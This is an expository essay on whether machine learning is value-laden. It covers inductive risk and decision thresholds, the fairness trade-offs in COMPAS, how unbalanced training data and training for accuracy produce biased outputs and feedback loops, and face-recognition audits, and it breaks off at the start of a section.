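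He argues that nearly everything in machine learning is value-laden if the term means only that values somewhere caused a choice, or that the choice affects something people value, since somebody decided that the project was worth doing. He therefore looks at people's reasons, and distinguishes those that motivate a choice from those that justify it. A politician might vote for better care for the elderly because he owns nursing homes, even though the needs of the elderly would justify the vote. An engineer's choice can likewise have an epistemic motive, an epistemic justification, or both.

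Sterkenburg then divides a learning algorithm into a general rule and the particular assumptions that go with it. The most common rule is to train for accuracy within a chosen class of possible models. A theorem supports this rule. If the examples are independent draws from the population the model will face, and the class of models is not too flexible, then with enough examples the chosen model will very probably do almost as well on new cases as the best model in the class. This gives anyone who wants accurate predictions a good reason to use the rule, whatever their politics. But the guarantee is relative to the chosen class, and no class is good in every situation, as Sterkenburg explains in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023).

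Designers can also choose the particular assumptions for epistemic reasons. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten postcode digits on letters passing through Buffalo, New York. They designed it around two facts about shapes: a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere, and a digit remains the same digit if it moves slightly. They built in these facts to make the network better at reading digits it had not seen.

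It may be impossible to fully justify a learning algorithm's inductive assumptions, as Hume's problem of induction suggests. Johnson thinks that people must stop justifying somewhere, and that the decision to stop is practical and so involves non-epistemic values. Sterkenburg answers that a lack of epistemic reasons does not by itself show that moral reasons play a role. If nothing can ultimately justify induction, then a concern for equality cannot do so either.

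But Sterkenburg finds non-epistemic judgements in how LeCun's team built the network. Their training method needed a smooth loss function, so they used the squared error instead of counting wrong answers. They also had to choose starting values for the parameters. Knowledge of digits did not determine either choice, and computational convenience influenced both.

This concession has limited bearing on the argument about ideology, because a preference for quick calculations, though not a guide to truth, is hardly a view about how society should be ordered. Sterkenburg leaves open whether the two are the same kind of value. He also admits that he found no clearly social or ethical values partly because he looked only at the learning step. In a real project, choosing the loss function partly means deciding what problem to solve.

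Justin Biddle, another philosopher, examined the whole process in 2022, taking as his example programs that predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. He found value judgements in how people frame the problem, choose the data, balance accuracy against explainability, define fairness, choose the form of the output and decide how much to reveal about the system once it is in use. Perfect data would settle at most one of these judgements, the choice of data.

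### The cost of being wrong

Johnson's strongest argument does not depend on where the assumptions come from. Richard Rudner made the same argument about science in 1953. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends, in Rudner's words, on "how serious a mistake would be". In Johnson's version of Rudner's example, engineers should demand more certainty about a seat belt buckle than about a trouser belt buckle. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake, together with the harm it would do, inductive risk.

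The same reasoning applies to any program whose predictions lead to action, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose a program estimates that a patient has a tumour with probability *p*, and the hospital must decide whether to operate. Operating on a healthy patient is a false positive, with cost c_FP. Leaving a tumour untreated is a false negative, with cost c_FN. The expected cost of operating is (1 − *p*) × c_FP, and that of not operating is *p* × c_FN. Operating is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which works out as

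*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a missed tumour is four times as bad as a needless operation, the threshold for operating is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If the tumour grows slowly and the operation is dangerous, a needless operation might be four times as bad as a missed tumour, and the threshold is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A patient whose probability of having a tumour is 0.5 has the operation in the first case but not in the second, although the data, the model and the estimate are the same. Better data would improve the estimate, but the hospital would still have to decide how bad each error is compared with the other.

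A designer cannot avoid the comparison by aiming for the most correct answers, because that sets the threshold at 0.5, which is right only if both mistakes are equally bad. Treating them as equally bad may be reasonable when sorting holiday photographs, but it is strange when detecting tumours.

The range of reasonable thresholds can be wide. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that failing to identify a future reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly labelling a defendant high-risk. By the formula above, a court using the lowest figure would act once the probability of reoffending reached about 0.28, and one using 15 would act at about 0.06. The two mistakes also harm different people, since a false alarm harms the defendant and a miss harms a future victim.

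Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, added that because the public treats scientists as authorities, they have a special duty to think about mistakes. Johnson thinks this applies at least as much to programs, whose mistakes can spread further than any one scientist's. Johnson also points out that the same error rate can be acceptable in one use and terrible in another. A program that recognises people 70 per cent of the time is good enough to switch on the lights in an office but not to stop a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians.

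Richard Jeffrey gave the best-known reply in 1956. He argued that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let others decide what to do. A program could do the same. The makers of COMPAS, which gives American judges risk scores for defendants, describe it similarly. In their guide, scoring is the first of five steps, and the people handling the case do the interpretation and planning.

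Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability means accepting that the probability is correct, which could also be a mistake. Jeffrey's defenders reply that having a degree of confidence does not involve accepting anything. Johnson does not try to settle this, but points out that many programs also classify people and things, and often act on the result without a human in between. Somebody has to set a threshold for these programs. Jeffrey's defence is much better for a program that only reports probabilities, though the judge then has to make the moral choice. Johnson also cites research in which risk scores swayed judges' rulings, so the program's report and the judge's decision are less separate in practice than on paper.

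### COMPAS and the choice between kinds of fairness

COMPAS also shows that a program can be fair by one reasonable standard and unfair by another. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have a low-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing for both races, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group reoffended.

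Chouldechova showed that both sides could be right, and that the differences ProPublica found follow from the property Northpointe defended. She used ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and four quantities for each group:

- the base rate, which is the share of the group who reoffend;
- the precision, which is the share of high-risk defendants who reoffend;
- the miss rate, which is the share of reoffenders whom the program calls low-risk;
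- the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders whom it calls high-risk.

Any three of these fix the fourth:

false-positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

The formula only involves counting people. For example, two groups of 1,000 might have base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, and a program might have a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 for both.

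| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 300 | 180 |
| Reoffenders missed | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 200 | 120 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The program labels 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group as high-risk. Its precision is 0.6, so there are two wrong high-risk labels for every three correct ones. Group A has more reoffenders than group B, so it gets more wrong labels, and it has fewer people who will not reoffend. Those people are therefore more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk as their counterparts in group B.

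In the Broward County data, the base rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. If precision and miss rates had been equal for both groups, this difference alone would have made the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders. The gap narrowed but remained large when Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

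A designer can equalise any two of precision, miss rate and false-positive rate, but must then let the third differ. Equalising the false-positive rates while keeping precision equal would have required raising the miss rate for Black defendants to about 70 per cent, a large loss of accuracy. Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to let precision differ, for example by using different thresholds for the two groups. People who object to treating defendants differently by race will dislike this, and the formula does not show that they are wrong.

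The conflict would disappear only if the base rates were equal or the program never labelled anybody wrongly. Perfect data might narrow the gap in base rates, because COMPAS's records show only who was caught. American police solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in the 2015 figures that Chouldechova cites. If they catch offenders from one group more often, the true base rates could be closer together than the recorded 51 and 39 per cent. But if complete records still showed a difference, the designer would have to choose between the kinds of fairness. A judge working without a computer would face the same choice, because the formula also holds for human predictions.

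Johnson reads the dispute as another case of inductive risk. Critics of COMPAS put more weight on false positives because imprisoning people who would not have reoffended does particular harm to Black Americans, whom the justice system already treats worse. Its defenders say that judges without the scores might be more biased, which is also an argument about the harm of mistakes. But Sterkenburg argues that a measure of fairness is part of the goal people set for a program, unlike a preference for simplicity, which helps the program get from data to a conclusion. So COMPAS is poor evidence that data leave a gap only morality can fill, though it is good evidence that people have to choose the goal and cannot do so on grounds of accuracy alone.

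### What researchers say they value

These arguments concern what designers must do in principle. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied what researchers say about their own work. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read more than 3,500 sentences from the papers' abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, and marked every property that a sentence presented as desirable. They started with a list of ethical principles from earlier research and added other values they found in the papers, for a total of 59.

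Performance appeared in 96 of the 100 papers, generalisation to new cases in 89, building on past work in 88, quantitative evidence in 85, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight did not mention any social need the work might serve, and only four rigorously explained how their work connected to one. Ninety-eight did not mention possible harm, including papers on identifying people in images and on swapping faces in videos.

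Two people independently marked 40 per cent of the papers. They agreed on 87 per cent of their decisions about sentences but, after allowing for chance, only moderately on which values each paper contained. They agreed much more closely on which values were most common overall. Since Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose influential papers, the counts reflect what the field rewarded rather than what a typical researcher thought, and the newest of the papers is now seven years old. A wider study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), lists ethics and effects on society among the ten common values found in a sample of 100 abstracts.

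A defender of the value-free ideal might even welcome these counts, because accuracy and generalisation are the epistemic values that the ideal recommends. The defender could add that leaving justice out of a paper about faster optimisation is not taking a political position, and that failing to discuss harm may be irresponsible but does not put a value into an algorithm.

The way the papers defined their values is better evidence. Birhane and colleagues found that "performance" consistently meant the share of correct answers, with every example counting equally. They call this a value-laden choice because it can neglect groups with few examples in the data. Of the 84 papers that praised efficiency, only 15 per cent valued needing few resources. More often, efficiency meant being able to train larger models on more data. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the field's values concentrate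 power among those who already have it. They also report that the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24 per cent in 2008–09 to 55 per cent in 2018–19. This is consistent with their conclusion, but it does not show that companies changed what researchers valued.

Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, suggest how values could influence the choice of model without anyone intending it. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, overtakes some other kinds of model only when data and computing power are plentiful. In 2012 a deep-learning model did very well in a competition to classify pictures from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million images. Researchers took this as a sign that deep learning would succeed elsewhere, and they increasingly compared models under the conditions that suited it. Companies then built chips and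 software for deep learning, which gave it a further advantage. The computing power behind leading models doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every 3.4 months afterwards. Dotan and Milli argue that judging models under conditions of plentiful data and computing power favours organisations with a lot of money and data, and does some harm to privacy and the environment.

Sterkenburg distinguishes the reasons for a choice from its effects. A researcher may choose deep learning only because it recognises pictures better, and the choice may help the largest companies, but their power is then an effect of the choice, not the reason for it. Deep learning also went on to do well in other fields, such as language processing, so its rise was not just the result of a test that happened to suit it. Dotan and Milli still make an important point, which is that the question of which model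 is more accurate often has no answer until somebody says how much data and computing power each may use.

### Which values belong in an algorithm?

*Algorithmic neutrality* makes a parallel argument about search engines. Even Sterkenburg agrees that real learning algorithms involve non-epistemic choices. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* declares the value-free ideal "dead and buried" in machine learning and asks which influences are legitimate. It says many engineers accept any value that does not reduce a model's measured performance. But a program can pass every technical test and still be wrong for its purpose. For example, a medical program that works well in one country may do harm in another where doctors trust it too much or too little.

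Douglas allows values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not to replace evidence. By her rule, a hospital may operate when the probability of a tumour is 0.2 because it thinks missed tumours are worse than needless operations. But it may not tell a patient that the probability is 0.6 when its best estimate is 0.2, even if it believes the operation is worth the risk.

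## How would unbalanced data and training for accuracy produce biased outputs?

Many people who say that AI is not neutral because of its data rely on an argument that James Zou, a data scientist, and Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science, made in *Nature* in July 2018. A typical program learns by maximising its overall accuracy on the training data. Zou and Schiebinger wrote that if one group appears in those data more often than others, the program will "optimize for those individuals because this boosts overall accuracy".

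One of Zou and Schiebinger's examples is ImageNet, the image collection behind deep learning's success in 2012. More than 45 per cent of its images came from the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's population. China and India together supplied 3 per cent, though they have 36 per cent of the population. Image-recognition programs labelled a photograph of an American bride in white "bride", "dress", "woman" and "wedding", but labelled a photograph of a North Indian bride "performance art" and "costume". Another example is Google Translate, which often turned phrases about women in Spanish news articles into "he said" or "he wrote". Zou and Schiebinger traced this to English texts, where masculine pronouns were twice as common as feminine ones.

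Step by step, the argument is:

1. Some groups supply more of the training examples than others.
2. Training for accuracy picks the model with the smallest average error over all the examples.
3. So each group's errors count in proportion to its share of the examples.
4. So training accepts errors on a small group to avoid errors on a large one.
5. So the finished model works better for the large group.

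Step 4 follows from step 3 only if the model cannot suit both groups at once, which is true in some cases but not in others.

### One cut-off for two groups

With two groups, A and B, the quantity that training makes small is

total error = (A's share × A's error rate) + (B's share × B's error rate)

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) use the same weighted sum for any number of groups. They point out that the total can be low even when one small group's error rate is high, as with speech recognisers that work well overall but badly for some accents.

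Suppose a program uses a test score to predict which students in two groups, A and B, will pass a course. In both groups, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Everyone in group A who scores above 0.5 will pass, but in group B only those who score above 0.7 will, perhaps because B took an easier version of the test. The program must use the same cut-off for both groups.

With a cut-off *c* between 0.5 and 0.7, the program wrongly fails the members of A who score between 0.5 and *c*, and wrongly passes the members of B who score between *c* and 0.7. A's error rate is therefore *c* − 0.5 and B's is 0.7 − *c*. A cut-off outside this range would produce more errors in both groups than a cut-off at the nearer end of the range.

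| | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.6 | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate for A | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Error rate for B | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Total error if A is 90% of the data | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| Total error if A is 51% of the data | 9.8% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Total error if A is 50% of the data | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The most accurate cut-off is 0.5 whether group A makes up 90 per cent of the data or 51 per cent, and in both cases all the errors are in group B. Between 0.5 and 0.7, each increase of 0.01 raises A's error rate by one percentage point and lowers B's by one, so it improves overall accuracy only if B is the larger group. If the groups are the same size, every cut-off in that range is equally accurate. A cut-off of 0.6 would give both groups the same error rate, but the reason for choosing it would have to be something other than accuracy.

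Whether a bare majority gets everything it needs or almost nothing also depends on the loss function. Hashimoto and colleagues consider a model that must give everyone the same number, although some users need −1 and the others need +1. If the penalty is the size of the error, the best answer is −1 whenever more than half of users need −1. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best answer is the average of what users need, which is −0.8 when 90 per cent need −1 but only −0.02 when 51 per cent do.

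If the program is allowed to use group membership, it can apply a cut-off of 0.5 to A and 0.7 to B and make no errors, whatever each group's share of the data. It could do the same if it had data on which version of the test each person took. If the right cut-off had been the same for both groups, making up only 1 per cent of the data would not have put B at a disadvantage, provided there were enough data to find that cut-off.

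So the conflict in step 4 arises only when the groups need different rules and the model cannot apply them, because it is too simple or lacks the information to tell the cases apart. A large neural network is rarely too simple, but its designers may withhold the information, sometimes for good reasons, since many people object to a program that judges applicants differently by race or sex.

This makes the bride a doubtful example of the argument. A photograph of a North Indian wedding contains plenty of information, and a network does not have to get worse at recognising white dresses to recognise red ones. A more likely explanation is that the programs were trained on too few such photographs labelled "bride".

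### Too few examples, and tests that miss the problem

A small group can also suffer simply because there is less to learn from. If someone estimates a proportion *p* from *n* examples, the estimate typically misses by about

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

When a proportion *p* is 0.5, the standard error of its estimate is half a percentage point with 10,000 examples and five points with 100. So the standard error is about ten times as large for a group with a hundredth of the examples.

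This error depends on how many examples a group supplies, not on its share of the data. A group that makes up 1 per cent of a billion examples still supplies ten million, which may be plenty. More data of the same kind can therefore fix this error, but not the cut-off problem. Even with a billion examples, B would still have an error rate of 20 per cent as long as A was larger and the program had only one cut-off.

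Engineers may not notice either problem, because the examples they hold back for testing usually have the same skew. In the example with 90 per cent A, the program would score 98 per cent on such a test despite being wrong about one in five members of B. If B made up 1 per cent of the data, the score would be 99.8 per cent, and a test on 1,000 people would include only about ten from B, too few to measure their error rate. Zou and Schiebinger mention a 2017 program that identified skin cancer from photographs. Its developers trained it on 129,450 images, fewer than 5 per cent of which showed dark-skinned people, and did not test it on dark-skinned people.

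### When "he" is always the best guess

The pronoun example involves a different kind of imbalance. *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* (Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla, 2022) distinguishes unequal numbers of people from different groups, such as more men than women among a bank's past applicants, from unequal numbers of the different answers, such as more approvals than refusals. The second is usually called class imbalance. The two often occur together, but class imbalance can do harm even when every group is the same size, because a program can be very accurate just by always giving the common answer. If one file in a hundred is malicious, a program that calls every file safe is right 99 per cent of the time but catches no malicious files.

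The Spanish word *dijo* can mean "he said" or "she said". Suppose that "he" is the right translation twice as often as "she", and that the context gives no clue. A program that always guesses "he" is right 67 per cent of the time. One that guesses randomly in proportion to the data, saying "he" two times out of three, is right (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3), or 56 per cent, of the time. Training for accuracy therefore favours always guessing "he", which turns a 2:1 ratio in the data into an output with no "she" at all.

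A program that gives probabilities can learn the 2:1 ratio accurately. Under the logarithmic penalty used to train language models, a program that gives "he" a probability of 2/3 has an average penalty of about 0.64. One that gives "he" a probability of 99 per cent has an average penalty of about 1.54, because its penalty is very large whenever the answer is "she". Training therefore pushes the program towards the true ratio. The exaggeration arises after training, if the designers have the program always output the most probable word.

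A system that samples its answers instead draws "he" with probability 2/3 and "she" with probability 1/3, so over many sentences its output has the same 2:1 ratio as the data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) makes the same point with photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses. If the data contain twice as many nurses as doctors, the most accurate program labels every woman a nurse, while a sampler labels two thirds of them nurses.

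Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, tested this on translation from German to English. They compared sampling with beam search, a common method that looks for a highly probable sentence. Where the human translation had "she", sampling also produced "she" 35 per cent of the time, and beam search only 4 per cent. To match the two systems' overall quality, Roberts and colleagues had trained the beam search system for much less time, which may explain part of the gap. But fully trained systems also leaned towards the more common pronoun when they used beam search. That pronoun is not always masculine. In translation into German it was *sie*, which can mean "she", "they" or "you", so there the exaggeration was towards the feminine.

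Developers still have a good reason to use search, which raised the fully trained system's score for similarity to human translations by 14 points. And even with sampling, the program would still call a particular woman in a news report "he" two times out of three.

Real samplers are also less faithful than the ideal one. Many language models have a setting called temperature. Setting it below 1 makes probable words more probable still, and at 0.5 a ratio of 2:1 becomes 4:1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that generative models over-represent the most common patterns in their training data. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that the choice of sampling method and its settings can raise or lower bias in image generators without retraining. According to *Position* (2026), making an image generator show women in each profession at a chosen rate is an open problem, since setting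 the training data to that rate is not enough.

A better remedy is to supply the missing information, as with group membership in the cut-off example. In *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, the Google engineer Melvin Johnson (2020) writes that the program used to translate the Turkish for "he or she is a doctor" with "he", and the same sentence about a nurse with "she". Google began offering both versions in December 2018. According to Google (2018), its engineers had sorted the training sentences into feminine, masculine and ungendered ones, and added a marker at the start of a sentence to specify which gender to produce. With the marker, the system no longer had to infer the gender.

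Sometimes the designers' choices cause a system to lose information about gender. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated translation is hopelessly sexist* reports that when Google translated between two languages that mark gender, it went through English. A word for a female historian became "historian", and the program then had to guess the gender for the target language. The unbalanced data explain why it guessed "male", but it had to guess only because the translation went through English. Other services, such as Bing Translator, kept the feminine form.

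### How often do programs exaggerate?

Researchers use the term "bias amplification" when a program's outputs are more skewed than its data. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured it in a program that names the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Women made up 67 per cent of the cooks in the training pictures, but 84 per cent in the program's descriptions of new pictures.

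The pronoun example suggests how this could happen. If the program could identify the cook's sex in half of the pictures and labelled all the other cooks "woman", it would label (0.5 × 67) + (0.5 × 100) = 83.5 per cent of the cooks as women. This is only an illustration, but it shows that the more often a program has to guess, the more it exaggerates.

Cooking was an unusually strong case. Across the 212 activities that Zhao and colleagues studied, the average amplification was 5 percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. Skews that were already strong in the training data tended to grow. Men were 88 per cent of the people tuning something, such as an instrument, in the training data, and 100 per cent in the predictions. Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the program's predictions so that the proportions for each activity stayed close to those in the training data.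 This removed about 40 per cent of the amplification with almost no loss of accuracy, which supports the idea that much of the problem lies in how a program selects its answers.

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) studied when models exaggerate the bias in their training data. They created two artificial groups by inverting some of the pictures, and controlled how closely inversion was correlated with the right answer. When the correlation was partial, the models consistently exaggerated it. When there was no correlation, there was no bias to amplify. The size of the effect depended on the size of the model, the amount of data and the length of training. Models that could recognise the group more easily than the right answer exaggerated the bias strongly early in training, but when the right answer was easier to recognise, their early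 predictions were less biased than the data.

So amplification is common but not inevitable. Comparisons of image generators with employment statistics are also mixed. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that GPT Image 1 exaggerated the gender gaps between occupations by about a quarter relative to US figures, while Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2 reduced them. Because these comparisons use labour market figures rather than the training data, they do not show whether the exaggeration was already in the data.

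### Feedback loops

Zou and Schiebinger add that the problem can reinforce itself. Each time a translation program writes "he said", it makes masculine pronouns slightly more common on the web, where developers collect the next training data. They fear that this could reverse a long decline in the ratio of masculine to feminine pronouns, which was about 4:1 in the 1960s.

Whether a loop like this keeps increasing the bias depends on how the program chooses its answers and how much new text people write. Suppose that half of all new text comes from people, who write "he" two times out of three, and half from a program that always writes "he". Then "he" makes up 83 per cent of the new pronouns. This is higher than the human rate, but it stays at 83 per cent as long as people keep writing half the text and do not change their habits. If the program instead samples its answers in proportion to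 how often people use them, it writes "he" 67 per cent of the time, and the overall share stays at the human rate.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a more general version of this. If a model reproduces the proportions in its training data exactly, then in each round of retraining

new gap = machine-written share of the training data × old gap

where the gap is the distance between the model's proportions and those in human text. A model that starts at 90 per cent "he", when people write 67 per cent, has a gap of about 23 points. Even if 80 per cent of each new training set is machine-written, the gap falls to about 2.5 points after ten rounds. With no human text at all, the gap stays where it is.

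A model that exaggerates an imbalance in its data can exaggerate it further when it is retrained on its own labels. Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly retrained the kind of image-labelling program that Zhao and colleagues had studied, each time adding some new pictures labelled by people and others labelled by the program. For activities in which 70 per cent of the people in the data were women, the program labelled 90 per cent of the people as women at the start and 97 per cent after 16 rounds in which it supplied 80 per cent of the new labels. Activities dominated by men became more male at the same time. In another test, half of the pictures showed dogs and the rest showed other animals or vehicles, and the predicted share of dogs rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds. This program had little exaggeration to pass on because it had predicted dogs at close to the right rate from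 the beginning.

For language models the evidence is mixed. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeatedly trained a small model on short biographies it had written itself, and measured how differently it recognised the occupations of men and women. When each biography began with a few lines of human writing, this gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell to 13.5. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the model's other abilities decline, but the gap in the second experiment ended almost where it began, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell considerably in both experiments. The model was also tiny by current standards and received no new human biographies, which Hardt's result suggests would have helped.

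People can also be part of the loop. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that people who work alongside AI tend to adopt its biases, and their decisions then shape the data for the next model. In that case, we can no longer rely on human-written text to correct the model's biases.

A different loop starts when people stop using a system that works badly for them, and so stop supplying it with data. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of users that started out equal in size, with a program that was almost equally accurate for both. Small random differences in accuracy made slightly more people in one group stop using the program. The retrained program then served that group worse, and after 500 rounds hardly anyone in the group still used it.

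The cut-off example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each group starts with about 1,000 users, with A slightly larger, and 1,000 new people join each group in every round. Users leave in proportion to the errors they experience, so A loses nobody and B loses 20 per cent of its users each round. B levels off at 5,000 users while A keeps growing, and after 50 rounds A makes up about 91 per cent of all users. A dataset with a large majority may therefore have started out almost balanced.

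Not every feedback loop favours the group with the most data. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied programs that send police to areas where officers have recorded crime before. In their model, an officer chooses between two areas with probability proportional to each area's recorded crimes, and can record new crimes only in the area visited. If visits turn up a crime 10 per cent of the time in one area and 11 per cent in the other, all patrols eventually go to the second. Including crimes reported by residents weakens this effect but does not remove it. People in the heavily patrolled area are over-represented in the data, but few would say that the program favours them. More data leads to better treatment much more often in programs that serve people, such as speech recognisers, than in programs that search for suspects.

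### Does unequal error amount to a value or an ideology?

The cut-off program does not refer to A or B. If B supplied 90 per cent of the data, the same training would choose 0.7, and the errors would affect A instead. Unlike a low bridge ordered by a racist official, the program can disadvantage the smaller group without anyone being prejudiced against it.

But minimising total mistakes is only one way to rank the outcomes. Among 1,000 people, 900 from A and 100 from B, a cut-off of 0.5 produces 20 mistakes, all of them in B. A cut-off of 0.6 produces 100 mistakes, 90 in A and 10 in B. Hashimoto and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that institutions should do as well as possible by whoever is worst off, and propose minimising the error rate in the worst-served group. That would favour 0.6, because the highest error rate in either group would be 10% rather than 20%.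 Someone who wants as few people as possible to suffer a mistake would choose 0.5, which is also a respectable moral view. The data cannot settle this disagreement, and an engineer who trains for accuracy in effect sides with the second view, though perhaps without a moral reason and without knowing that the groups differ.

A preference for whatever is common in the data is not in itself a political ideology. The same rule favours American brides in one dataset and the pronoun *sie* in another. It could reproduce an ideology if the training texts already contained one, with the same side in the majority on question after question. Finding out whether they do requires examining the texts, since the argument about training for accuracy cannot settle it.

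The argument also leaves out unfairness that involves no error. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) points out that a perfectly accurate model has no bias amplification, and warns that the measure treats the correlations in the data as the correct target. The program that correctly predicts that women will accept lower salaries would show no bias amplification. Zou and Schiebinger also raised this difficulty, asking whether data should represent the world as it is or a world that many people would aspire to.

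## Does balancing the data remove the bias?

If a program works badly for a group because too few of its training examples come from that group, balancing the data should help. Researchers can test this by training the same program many times and changing only the mix of people in the data. Giving each group an equal share of the data closed the gap between groups in some of these experiments but left much of it in others, and in a few it made the program slightly worse for the group that had been in the minority.

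### Gender Shades and later audits

The best-known evidence of unequal performance comes from *Gender Shades*, in which Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that labelled faces as male or female. They used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They made this collection because existing collections contained too few people with darker skin. Women with darker skin made up only 4.4 per cent of the people in one of these, IJB-A, compared with 21.3 per cent in the new collection.

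The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of the darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men. In a test with IJB-A's mix of people, a 34.7 per cent error rate among darker-skinned women would lower overall accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points.

Unbalanced training data is a plausible cause of the gap, and many people concluded that it was the cause, but Buolamwini and Gebru tested finished products and counted the people in public test collections, not in the companies' own training data. Prospect's *how to make better algorithms* reports that results on darker faces improved once companies supplied better data, and that IBM built a new collection using pictures from Bollywood films. But companies may change other things when they retrain a product, so the improvement does not isolate the effect of the data.

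Later audits looked at face recognition, the task of deciding whether two pictures show the same person. In a false match, the system decides that pictures of two different people show the same person, which might lead the police to an innocent suspect. In a false non-match, it decides that two pictures of the same person show different people, which might lock someone out of their own phone. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) summarises the main results. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found more false matches for African Americans than for white people, and more for women than for men. White people had more false non-matches in good police photographs, but African Americans had more in poorer pictures. NIST did not investigate the causes of these differences.

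Krishnapriya and colleagues tested whether dark skin itself causes false matches, as newspapers often claimed. Using police photographs of African American men, they looked at pairs of different men whom the program had scored as very similar, the pairs most likely to cause false matches. The range of skin tones in these pairs was about the same as in pairs with average scores, so among these men, at least, darker skin did not make false matches more likely.

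### Changing the share of women

Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, started with two large collections of faces, VGGFace2 and MS1MV2, both with more men than women. From each they made seven training sets: the full collection, a version with enough men removed to make the numbers equal, and five smaller sets of equal size in which the share of women was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. They trained a network on each set with each of three loss functions, for a total of 42 trainings, and tested the trained networks on four groups of photographs.

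The program trained on MS1MV2 with the newest loss function, combined margin, had the best results. The table gives its accuracy on police photographs of white people. Accuracy here is the percentage of true matches the program accepted when its threshold allowed one false match in 100,000 comparisons.

| Share of women in the training data | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50 | 94.94 |
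| 25% | 99.21 | 96.51 |
| 50% | 99.24 | 97.45 |
| 75% | 98.59 | 97.57 |
| 100% | 90.91 | 97.71 |

Leaving women out of the training data did make the program less accurate for them. Raising their share from zero to 50 per cent cut the true matches that the program missed from about 5.1 to 2.6 per cent. But raising it from 50 to 100 per cent cut the misses by only another quarter of a percentage point, and with equal shares the program was still more accurate for men. The two larger collections with equal numbers of men and women gave similar results. Accuracy was higher for men in 22 of 24 comparisons across both collections, the three loss functions and the four test groups.

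With the best program, the accuracy gap between the sexes was smallest on all four tests when women made up 75 per cent of the data. (The paper's abstract mistakenly reverses this.) Someone who wants equal accuracy could aim for that share, but on most of the tests the program was slightly more accurate for both sexes with some other mix.

The loss function also changed the effect of balancing. With VGGFace2 and a standard loss function, removing the surplus pictures of men raised accuracy for African American women from 70.1 to 84.8 per cent. With the combined margin loss, removing the same pictures lowered it from 86.7 to 82.8 per cent, although the number of pictures of women had not changed. A network presumably also learns something about faces in general from pictures of men. Albiero and colleagues trained each combination only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but the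 difference between a gain of 15 points and a loss of 4 is less likely to be.

### Less face in the picture

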